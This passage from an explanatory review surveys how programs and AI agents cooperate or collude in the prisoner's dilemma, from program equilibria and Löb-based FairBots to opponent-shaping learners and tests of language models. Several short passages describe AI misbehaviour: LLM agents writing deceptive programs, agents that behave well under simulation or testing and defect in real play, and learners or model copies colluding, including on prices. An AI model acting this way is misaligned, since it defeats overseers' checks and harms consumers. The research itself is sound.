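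It can also be hard to tell from the moves whether a handshake took place. In a 2005 league that allowed one program per entrant, Slany and Kienreich noticed that two low-scoring programs kept cooperating while the winner defected against them, which looked like a secret team. But the same two programs also gave in to Slany and Kienreich's own high-scoring entry, with which they had no arrangement. The most likely explanation was coincidence. The winner and Slany and Kienreich's entry both occasionally offered to cooperate to end runs of mutual defection, and these offers happened to trigger the two programs' cooperative behaviour.

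Even with the code, an organiser can't always tell whether two programs are colluding. Slany and Kienreich define a simple form of collusion in which, after i opening moves, one program defects j times in a row while the other cooperates. They then take an arbitrary program M and build a player that first runs M and, only if M finishes, cooperates i times and then defects j times. Its partner always cooperates. The pair fits the definition if and only if M finishes, so a perfect test for collusion could also determine whether any given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved no test can do. This is less of an obstacle in a real tournament with a time limit on each move, because an organiser can run the two programs and watch how they play, although that won't show whether anyone planned it.

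### Cooperating with an exact copy

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which the players submit programs instead of moves. Each program receives the other's code and then makes a single move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge summarise the best-known example as "If his program is the same as mine, then I cooperate, otherwise I defect". If A's and B's principals both submit this program, the texts match, so both sides cooperate and earn 3 points each. If A's principal submits anything else, B's program defects and A earns at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even with no future rounds to punish cheating.

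Programs can cooperate by reading each other's code because the code is a commitment. In an ordinary one-round game, A can promise to deliver and then cheat, but here B's move depends on A's actual program. The one-round trade described earlier therefore no longer needs a deposit, but it still needs a trusted third party to guarantee that the program B reads is the one A runs.

The folk theorem has a counterpart for programs that read each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that such programs can sustain in a single round the range of payoffs that otherwise requires repeated play between patient players. That range still includes mutual defection and many unequal bargains.

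The exact-copy program is also very fragile. Suppose the two principals, working separately, submit these programs:

```
if other_code == my_code: cooperate; else: defect
if other_code ==  my_code: cooperate; else: defect
```

The second program has an extra space after the equals signs. Both programs follow the same rule and both principals want to cooperate, but the texts differ, so both programs defect and each side earns 1 point. In practice the principals would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

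### Cooperating by proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and others described one called *FairBot*, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots seem to face a circular problem, since each must determine what the other will do before it can decide. *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBots A and B both cooperate. The argument runs as follows.

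1. Suppose there is a proof of P. A's search will then turn up a proof that B cooperates, so A cooperates. B cooperates for the same reason, so P is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on how the two programs work, which the formal system can describe. The system can therefore prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Since a proof exists, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

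Step 1 only supposes that a proof exists, and Löb's theorem is needed to show that it does. A real program has to stop searching eventually, but a version of the argument still works if the search limit is high enough.

The two FairBots can have different authors and different code. FairBot also cannot be exploited as long as its formal system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will too.

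A small change to FairBot's rule can lead to mutual defection, even if the new rule looks friendlier. Suppose two programs each cooperate *unless* they can prove that the other will defect, so that cooperation is the default. Let P be the statement that both defect. If there is a proof of P, each program finds it and defects, so P is true. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both programs defect.

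FairBot also earns less than it could against a program that always cooperates, getting 3 points by cooperating when it could get 5 by defecting. *PrudentBot*, from the same researchers, requires proof that the other program will cooperate with it, as FairBot does, but it also requires proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

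The second test needs a slightly stronger formal system. To prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. FairBot could find such a proof if the axioms contradicted each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot has to add the assumption that the original axioms are consistent as an extra axiom.

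One argument for exploiting unconditional cooperators, besides the extra points, is that it stops them from spreading. In a population of FairBots, unconditional cooperators do just as well as everyone else and may become common by chance. Any defector that then arrives can exploit them.

### Cooperating by simulation

Searching for proofs is slow, so program A could instead run program B and see what it does. But if B also runs A, A's simulation of B has to simulate A, which has to simulate B, and so on without end.

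Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that has a small probability ε (epsilon) of cooperating without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 5%, the chain of simulations is 20 levels long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

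Oesterheld's program plays a single round much like tit-for-tat, but it simulates the other player's move instead of remembering it. If A uses this program and B occasionally defects, A's simulation of B defects just as often, and A copies those defections with probability 1 − ε. The limit on ε is therefore the same as for forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat, which is 1/3 at these payoffs. Against a constant defector, a program with ε at 5% averages 0.95 points, slightly less than the 1 point it would get by always defecting.

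An extra space in the opponent's code makes no difference to a program that simulates its opponent. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer say the main advantage of such programs is that they treat two opponents that act alike in the same way. Simulation takes computing time, which matters if each simulation needs a lot of it. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows for this by reducing the players' payoffs according to how long their programs run. Simulation also assumes that the opponent behaves the same way whether or not the move is real. An opponent that could detect a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

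None of this guarantees that people will write such programs. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes an online contest with 21 entries that could read each other's source code. Some were quite intricate, but the top three ignored the other program's code and moved at random. Their scores were 39, 38 and 36, so luck may have decided their order. The winner was more likely to defect than cooperate. Still, reading code carefully gave no clear advantage, perhaps because too few other programs were worth cooperating with.

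### Language models as authors and readers

Writing a program that reasons about other programs used to take considerable skill, but language models may now be able to do it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well leading models could read a program, predict its behaviour and classify its strategy. In a second task, language-model agents wrote programs to play on their behalf, both in pairs and in evolving populations. The agents could revise their programs between games after seeing the results.

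Some of the resulting programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. The researchers conclude that such games are a workable setting for studying cooperation and steering agents towards it. The deceptive programs are a reason for caution, though, because open code can make trust unnecessary only if the reader understands the code.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses a language model as an "approximate interpreter" that reads the other player's policy and predicts how it will behave. This avoids the practical difficulties of exact comparison and formal proof. A language model can recognise that two programs follow the same rule even if one has an extra space or is in a different programming language. But this approach loses FairBot's safety guarantee, which depends on never accepting a false proof. A language model might well be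 misled by a persuasive comment that misdescribes the code.

*Proof assistants*, which check every step of a proof mechanically, could restore the guarantee. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) examines eight programs under full transparency. They include one that always cooperates, one that always defects, a form of tit-for-tat, one that defects unless it can prove cooperation (as FairBot does) and one that cooperates unless it can prove defection. Every pairing's outcome has a proof in the proof assistant Lean, which makes 36 pairings if each program also meets its own copy. The researchers wrote some of the proofs by hand, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote the rest, with Lean checking its work.

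This division of labour is sensible because the language model does the creative part, finding a proof, and Lean rejects any mistakes. The researchers also repeat their analysis with three variants of the set, since the equilibria depend on which programs the players can choose. But all eight are small, precisely defined programs, unlike a language-model agent.

### Agents without readable code

A neural network's program text is short and reveals little about its behaviour, which depends mostly on its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee an understanding of them, so each of the three methods runs into difficulties.

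Exact comparison is the easiest to carry out. Two firms could check that their agents have the same weights by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each file. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and everything it has read so far. B's principal could run the same model as A's and instruct it to cheat. Small differences in wording can also matter. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) cites a finding by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos that a circuit inside a language model suppresses equilibrium play when the prompt names the prisoner's dilemma, but not when the labels are neutral. Matching weights are therefore rather weak evidence that an agent will cooperate, and anyone with access to the model can copy them.

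Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, but nobody can yet prove that a large language model will honour a contract in every conversation it might have. There is some progress towards reading weights directly. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* builds on work from 2026 in which language models read and wrote the trained weights of other networks. It tests these abilities on policies for games, where researchers can calculate the right answer exactly. These methods are still far from being able to read the weights of an agent that handles a firm's trades.

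Simulation looks the most practical, because A can run B without understanding it. But A would need B's weights and full instructions, and B's principal is unlikely to hand over instructions that include the highest price it will pay. A trusted third party could run the simulation instead, but then the agents depend on an outsider again. Simulation also fails when an agent recognises that it is being tested, as language models may do.

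### Copies of one model

Two copies of the same model might not need to read each other's code to cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that players who reason identically will reach the same answer, so they should compare only the outcomes in which both make the same move. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, so he concluded that both should cooperate, even in a single round. He called this reasoning *superrationality*.

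The usual reply is that A's choice has no effect on B's, so A earns more by defecting whatever B does, even if B is a copy. This is the view of *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what it causes. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates it by what A should expect to happen, given that A chooses it. If A cooperates, that is a reason to expect its copy to cooperate too. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this dispute because B reads A's code, so A's code affects B's move.

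Under the evidential view, the resemblance does not have to be perfect. Suppose A believes its copy will make the same move with probability p. Cooperating earns 3p on average, and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies with identical prompts and no randomness would easily exceed this threshold. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and two copies that each independently cooperate half the time will match only half the time. Copies that work for different firms also have different instructions, which lowers p further.

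If copies do cooperate for this reason, blocking their communication would not stop them. That would be welcome if they were trading data for computing time, but not if they were setting prices for competing shops.

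## Do programs that learn by trial and error come to cooperate?

Most of the programs described so far followed rules that were fixed before they met, either written by a person or learned in training. Other agents keep learning while they interact, so each one's partner keeps changing. An *independent learner* adjusts its own policy to earn more, as if the other player were a fixed part of its environment.

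### Why a simple learner defects

Suppose A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, and neither remembers earlier rounds. A's average payoff is

3pq + 0p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

Many learning programs follow the *gradient*, meaning they change their policy in small steps in the direction that raises their payoff fastest. If A treats q as fixed, raising p changes A's payoff at the rate −(1 + q). This rate is negative whatever B does, so A learns to cheat. A learns this faster when B cooperates, since the rate is −2 if B always cooperates and −1 if B always cheats.

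Suppose both agents start by cooperating half the time, and at every step each changes its probability of cooperating by a tenth of the rate at which its payoff changes with that probability. Their probabilities fall from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.215, 0.09 and then zero, and their payoffs fall from 2.25 points a round to 1. Each step would have raised an agent's payoff if the other agent had kept its probability fixed.

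By the same formula, raising q increases A's payoff at the rate 4 − p, which is at least 3. A therefore has more to gain from a change in B's behaviour than from any change in its own, but as an independent learner it ignores this because it assumes that q is fixed.

### What memory adds

If the agents remember the last round, B's move can depend on what A just did. Suppose B's chance of cooperating is higher by r after A cooperates than after A cheats. One extra cooperative move still costs A 1 + q now, but it also raises B's chance of cooperating next round by r. The total effect on A is

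−(1 + q) + δr(4 − p).

Against tit-for-tat, r is 1. When both players are cooperating, the total is −2 + 3δ. This is positive if δ is above 2/3, the threshold found earlier for tit-for-tat. So a learner with memory can learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates.

Cooperation is harder to learn when both programs are beginners. If their starting policies are random, r is zero on average. If both cooperate half the time and δ is 0.96, r has to exceed about 0.45 before cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting. Neither program has much incentive to raise r that far, because B gains from reciprocating only if A's policy changes in response, and an independent learner treats the other's policy as fixed.

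Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested this with learners that used memory-one strategies, plus a probability of cooperating in the first round. The payoffs were 0, −1, −2 and −3, and δ was 0.96, well above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5, so mutual cooperation was an equilibrium. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost the same as the −2 they would have got if both had always defected.

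### Q-learning compared with people

*Q-learning* is a simple and widely studied form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of estimates, written Q(s, a), of how much it will earn in the long run if it makes move a in situation s. With one round of memory there are four situations and two moves, so the table has eight entries. After each round the program updates the entry it has just used:

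new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × highest Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes it *explores* by choosing at random. As *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes the problem, each learner faces an environment made up of the game and the other learner's current strategy. This environment is fixed at any given moment but changes as the other learner learns.

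Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared pairs of Q-learners with people. They set T, P and S at 50, 25 and 12, and set R, the reward for mutual cooperation, at 32, 40 or 48, which gives grim-trigger thresholds of 0.72, 0.4 and 0.08. They used four values of δ, making twelve versions of the game. For each version they trained 1,000 pairs until the policies had settled, then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. The human figures come partly from earlier experiments and partly from new sessions with 240 people. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, with Q-learners first and people second.

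| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| **0.75** | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| **0.90** | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| **0.95** | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Both groups generally cooperated more as R and δ rose, but the Q-learners needed much stronger incentives. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where δ is well above the threshold of 0.4, the Q-learners hardly ever cooperated, while people cooperated 60% of the time. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) maps the combinations of payoffs and δ at which Q-learners start to cooperate. At that frontier, the share of cooperative strategies rises more steeply the further the game is from the grim-trigger threshold.

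The learners get stuck because, once both defect in every situation, one that tries cooperating alone earns 12 instead of 25 and gains nothing from it later. To do better, both would have to try cooperating in the same round. If each explores 10% of the time and picks either move with equal probability when it does, this happens about once in 400 rounds.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to both sides. The human figures include rounds in which people were still learning the game, whereas the Q-learners' figures come from after they had finished learning. But people came to the laboratory with a lifetime's experience of cooperating, and the Q-learners started with none.

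### What the Q-learners learned

People and Q-learners also cooperated in different ways. Kasberger and colleagues estimate that strategies from the grim-trigger and tit-for-tat families accounted for 83% to 95% of human play in the four versions with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9. The Q-learners almost never learned grim trigger, but they learned some tit-for-tat. They also learned *win-stay, lose-shift*, which people hardly use, and a strategy the researchers call *win-shift, lose-shift*.

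Win-shift, lose-shift cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. The strategy is easy to exploit. At R = 48, a player that defects when the other cooperates earns 50 instead of 48 and loses nothing afterwards. Even so, win-shift, lose-shift was the most common strategy at R = 48 when δ was 0.9 or more. Its share rose from 56% at δ = 0.9 to 64% at δ = 0.95, which is why cooperation fell slightly between those two cells of the table.

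This strategy seems to be an accident of how the learners update their tables. When two learners defect all the time, each one's estimate for defecting after mutual defection can fall below its estimate for cooperating. If both switch at about the same time, each earns 48, and this good result reinforces cooperating after mutual defection but doesn't change their habit of defecting in the other three situations.

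At δ = 0.95, more exploration increased cooperation when R was high and reduced it when R was low. Increasing the average number of random tries per table entry from 20 to 1,000 raised cooperation to about 85% for R = 40 and 91% for R = 48, both slightly above the human rates, but cut it from 38% to 8% for R = 32. With more exploration, win-stay, lose-shift also became the most common strategy in the four most favourable versions. The payoffs may partly explain this, because constant defection against win-stay, lose-shift earns an average of 37.5 points here, which is less than steady cooperation earns at R = 40 or 48 but more than it earns at R = 32.

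These learners always trained with the same partner. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched learners at random within groups of ten, as experimenters do with people, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim trigger. The strategies learned therefore depend heavily on the training arrangement, but the low level of cooperation looks more robust. The researchers note that groups of ten also train for longer, which may account for some of the difference.

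Other work confirms that defection isn't inevitable. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning in self-play can converge to win-stay, lose-shift. Dolgopolov shows that even Q-learners with no memory of past moves can settle on outcomes that are not equilibria of the one-round game. The gradient calculation doesn't rule this out, because a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the move it has just made, so its estimate for the other move can be long out of date. Kasberger and colleagues cite a study by Boczoń and others in which Q-learners cooperated more when they updated this way than when they updated their estimates for both moves every round. Economists have studied the same algorithm mostly in price competition, where cooperation means high prices.

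The reward matters as much as the algorithm. In *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, Goodman (2018) trained Q-learners for a tournament in which the overall winner took everyone's points and could share them with its team. The learners learned to recognise each other by their moves and collude, much as the Southampton team had programmed its entries to do in 2004. Learners from separate training runs could also collude with each other without further training.

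### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cheating is as easy as cooperating, because each is a single move. In most real situations, an agent has to learn how to do either. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied this with two small video games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). The players were independent Q-learners that used neural networks instead of tables.

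In *Gathering*, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and the apples grow back after a while. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a time. Removing the other player earns no points directly but leaves all the apples to the shooter, so the researchers counted frequent firing as defection. After 40 million steps of training, the players fired more where apples grew back slowly and where removal lasted longer. They mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful.

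In *Wolfpack*, two wolves hunt a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the distance was greater. Some learned to meet first and then hunt, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

The researchers matched policies trained in peaceful and in aggressive conditions against each other and recorded the average payoffs to find out what kind of game the learners were playing. In both games, many of the payoff tables were prisoner's dilemmas. In Gathering, for example, two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets.

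But larger neural networks had opposite effects in the two games, making players more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better at learning difficult behaviour. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting with a partner takes more skill than hunting alone. The payoff table doesn't show which behaviour is harder to learn, so we can't use it alone to predict whether a more capable agent will be more cooperative or more aggressive.

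Learners that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games, even though a high δ makes cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because firing takes a little effort now but brings more apples later. When apples were very abundant, even patient learners had no reason to fire.

### Learning that takes the other's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues tried to correct the independent learner's mistake. Their method, *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), has A choose its next step as if B were about to take a learning step too.

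Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define A's and B's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs, discounted by δ. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the gradient with respect to θ₁, and ∇₂ for the gradient with respect to θ₂. With a step size of α, an independent learner updates its policy by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁.

LOLA assumes that B is an independent learner whose next step will be η∇₂V₂, where η is B's step size. A then tries to maximise its payoff *after* that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂). To a first approximation, the rule becomes

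θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The new last term has two main parts. ∇₂V₁ measures how much A would gain from each possible change in B's policy. ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how B's next learning step would change if A altered its own policy, which A calculates by differentiating through that step. Multiplied together, they give A's gain from influencing what B learns.

LOLA doesn't help if the players have no memory. In the one-round game, B's own gradient is −(1 + p), so the more A cooperates, the more B gains by cheating. LOLA's extra term is therefore −αη(4 − p), which makes A learn to defect even faster.

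With memory, A can influence B more usefully, by reciprocating. If r is now the strength of A's response to B's last move, B's gain from an extra cooperative move includes the term δr(4 − q). At δ = 0.96 and q = 0.5, raising r by 0.1 makes cooperating worth about 0.34 points more to B. A benefits when B cooperates, so LOLA pushes A towards something like tit-for-tat.

In the experiment, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while independent learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues put the probability that the agents played tit-for-tat at 81% for LOLA, 66.4% for a version of LOLA that estimated its gradients from sampled games, and 20.8% for independent learners. The independent learners' average shows that their 20.8% meant little in practice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of unexpected AI behaviour, reports that the researchers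 were surprised to see tit-for-tat emerge.

LOLA also outscored an independent learner when the two played each other, averaging −1.28 to the learner's −1.54. Both did better than two independent learners, which averaged −1.99 in this comparison, but LOLA gained more. Two LOLA agents did best, at −1.04 each. A more elaborate agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA gained nothing from that assumption, and both players did slightly worse.

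The team then tried the *Coin Game*, in which a red player and a blue player each earn 1 point for any coin they pick up. If a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins of either colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's policy from its moves, which suggests that much of LOLA's success depended on direct access to that policy.

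### Weaknesses of LOLA and attempts to fix them

LOLA's most obvious weakness is that it needs access to the other agent's weights, which competing firms are unlikely to share. It also assumes that the other player is an independent learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, and it can push two agents away from a stable pair of policies where independent learners would have stayed.

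Several methods keep the basic idea but fix parts of it. Stable opponent shaping (SOS) blends LOLA with a more cautious rule that has strong convergence guarantees. COLA is designed to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), or POLA, calculates each update differently, using a proximal-point method. *LOQA* (2024) models the other player as a Q-learner.

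A later method, *Advantage Alignment*, is much simpler to run. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the agent's average action in that situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which adds a term to A's own advantage. This term is the sum of A's past advantages, with older ones counting less, multiplied by B's advantage from the current actions. It favours actions that are good for B when things have recently gone better than expected for A, and actions that are bad for B when they have gone worse. This resembles tit-for-tat, but it also works in complicated games and with more than two agents. A still needs some estimate of what is good for B.

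*Model-free opponent shaping*, or M-FOS, treats the whole learning process as one long game instead of modelling how the other agent learns. A plays many rounds, B updates its policy, A observes how B now behaves, and so on. A's reward covers the entire sequence, so A can learn which behaviour eventually makes B a better partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) presents this as an answer to LOLA's short-sightedness. However, A has to observe B through many updates and must change more slowly than B.

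Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, developed a method that avoids LOLA's second derivatives and uses neural networks that can process long histories of another agent's behaviour. To explain why awareness of learning leads to cooperation, they proposed that an agent does best against an independent learner by extorting it, but that when two learning-aware agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating. Agents therefore need to train with both independent learners, which lead them to extort, and other learning-aware agents, which turn the extortion into cooperation.

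### Training against varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that all of this special machinery may be unnecessary. The team, mostly at Google, trained agents built on *sequence models*, neural networks that use everything that has happened so far to predict what comes next. Such a network can adapt to a new partner during a game without changing its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

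Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against an opponent with a fixed policy. That policy consisted of five probabilities, like the policies in the LOLA experiment, but they were chosen at random. Games lasted 100 rounds, and nobody told the learners which kind of partner they had. The team tried a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a new one in which the agent uses its own predictions to simulate how the game might continue. Both led to cooperation between learners.

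Two further tests indicate why. The learners ended up defecting when they trained only with each other, and also when the team told them at the start of each game which fixed policy they faced, or that they faced another learner. In both cases they had little reason to work out during play what sort of partner they had.

The team then took the process apart:

1. An agent trained only against fixed opponents learned to identify each one during the game and to play the best reply.
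2. The team froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, exploiting its habit of adapting.
3. Two of these extortioners then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards more cooperation within a game, and training reinforced the change from one game to the next.

Two extortioners of the kind Press and Dyson described earn only 1 point a round against each other, because neither will change its rule. These agents could change theirs, so the same pressure led them to cooperate.

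The result is encouraging because language models also learn in context and train on varied material, and Weis and colleagues suggest that cooperation might emerge among them in a similar way. But their experiment used small networks and a single two-player game with a fixed length of 100 rounds. The researchers consider this long enough for small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but backward induction could undermine cooperation between agents that can keep track of the rounds.

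*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (October 2026) takes a more direct approach. Its agent learns two policies at once, one cooperative and one defecting. It estimates the value of the game to the other player by using its own estimates with the roles exchanged. The cooperative policy adds this value to the agent's own, and the defecting policy subtracts it. The agent then switches between the two policies as tit-for-tat does. It doesn't need to know the other player's rewards or train both players' policies in advance. Foerster and colleagues had criticized an earlier method of this type because its designers wrote the reciprocity in by hand. That objection matters if the aim is to explain how cooperation arises, but much less if the aim is just to build an agent that cooperates.

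### Which methods need to know how the other player learns

| Method | Needs the other's learning rule? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent gradient learning, Q-learning | No, it treats the other as fixed | Only its own payoffs and what it observes |
| LOLA, SOS, COLA, POLA | Yes, or an assumption about it | The other's policy, or an estimate from its moves |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | An assumption about how the other chooses its actions | An estimate of what benefits the other |
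| M-FOS | No | A view of the other's behaviour over many updates |
| Training against varied partners | No | A wide range of training partners |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation | No | The other's moves and a way to exchange roles |

For the two trading agents, LOLA in its original form is the least practical choice, because B's principal would have to reveal B's policy. Training against varied partners requires nothing from B's principal, but it leads to cooperation only if B also adapts. If B never adapts, A will look for the best reply to B's behavior, and if B always delivers, the best reply is to cheat.

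## How do language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma?

A Q-learner starts with an uninformed table and has to learn its policy from rewards. A language model can play sensibly from the first round, because its training text covers how people treat each other and includes decades of writing about this game. Nobody designed the resulting policy, and even the developer may not know what it is until somebody tests the model.

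### How the experiments work

Researchers usually give the model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the results of earlier rounds, and ask for its next move. The model doesn't retain previous requests, so the researchers' software adds each new result to the history and resends the whole prompt. The opponent may be a fixed strategy, another model or a person. Most studies report how often the model cooperated, which depends heavily on the opponent. Tit-for-tat, for example, always cooperates with a copy of itself and almost never with a constant defector.

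In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. Each model's answers describe a memory-one strategy, so the researchers could calculate how that strategy would perform against any opponent.

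In a third design, the model writes a complete strategy before the game starts, and the strategy then runs as a program. This tests what strategies a model can write, but the model may not follow the same strategy when it chooses each move itself.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, reviews early experiments in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as people. GPT-4 was less forgiving. Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2023 that it defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected once, much as the grim trigger strategy would.

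### How models open and how they respond to cheating

Pal and colleagues used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They called the moves L and R so that the labels would not suggest cooperation or cheating. The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers in each situation.

| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After being cheated | After cheating a cooperator | After both cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
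| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | about 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

All five models nearly always opened by cooperating and kept cooperating while their partner did. They differed mainly in how they responded to cheating. GPT-4o played grim trigger, Gemini played something close to win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama played a version of generous tit-for-tat. Claude used a strategy called *Forgiver*, which defects only if it cooperated in the last round and the other player cheated. Unlike tit-for-tat, Forgiver returns to cooperation after both players have cheated.

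That difference helps when players make mistakes. After an accidental defection, two Forgivers take turns cheating each other, as two tit-for-tat players would. But any further mistake returns them to cooperation, so if mistakes are rare, they spend about half their time cooperating and half taking turns cheating. They average 2.75 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

Like win-stay, lose-shift, Forgiver cooperates every other round with a player that always defects. This punishment is too light to deter a player that discounts the future even slightly. Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were equilibria in an endless game without discounting. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies were still equilibria.

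Claude's strategy nevertheless won 12 of the 15 tournaments that the researchers ran among the five models' strategies under different conditions. However, it faced only other mostly cooperative strategies, and Axelrod's tournaments showed how much a strategy's success can depend on the other entrants.

In studies of actual play, Gemini models forgave less than Claude models, but the reported rates differ widely. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time after being cheated, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%. The only other players in that tournament were one that moved at random and a program that tried to work out its opponent's strategy. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports rates of 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.3%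 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The models differ, and so does the way forgiveness is measured. Affonso counts every round after the opponent defected, including those where both players defected, and some of his opponents always defected, so it made no sense to keep forgiving them. GPT-4o mini's rate was only 16% when Payne and Alloui-Cros placed it among classic strategies with the same chance of the game ending. A forgiveness rate therefore depends on the opponents as well as the model.

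### When the game is likely to end

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies with above-average scores gained copies at the expense of the others. The researchers told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves by the two stronger models.

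| Chance of ending | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85 | 88 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77 | 87 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2 | 96 |

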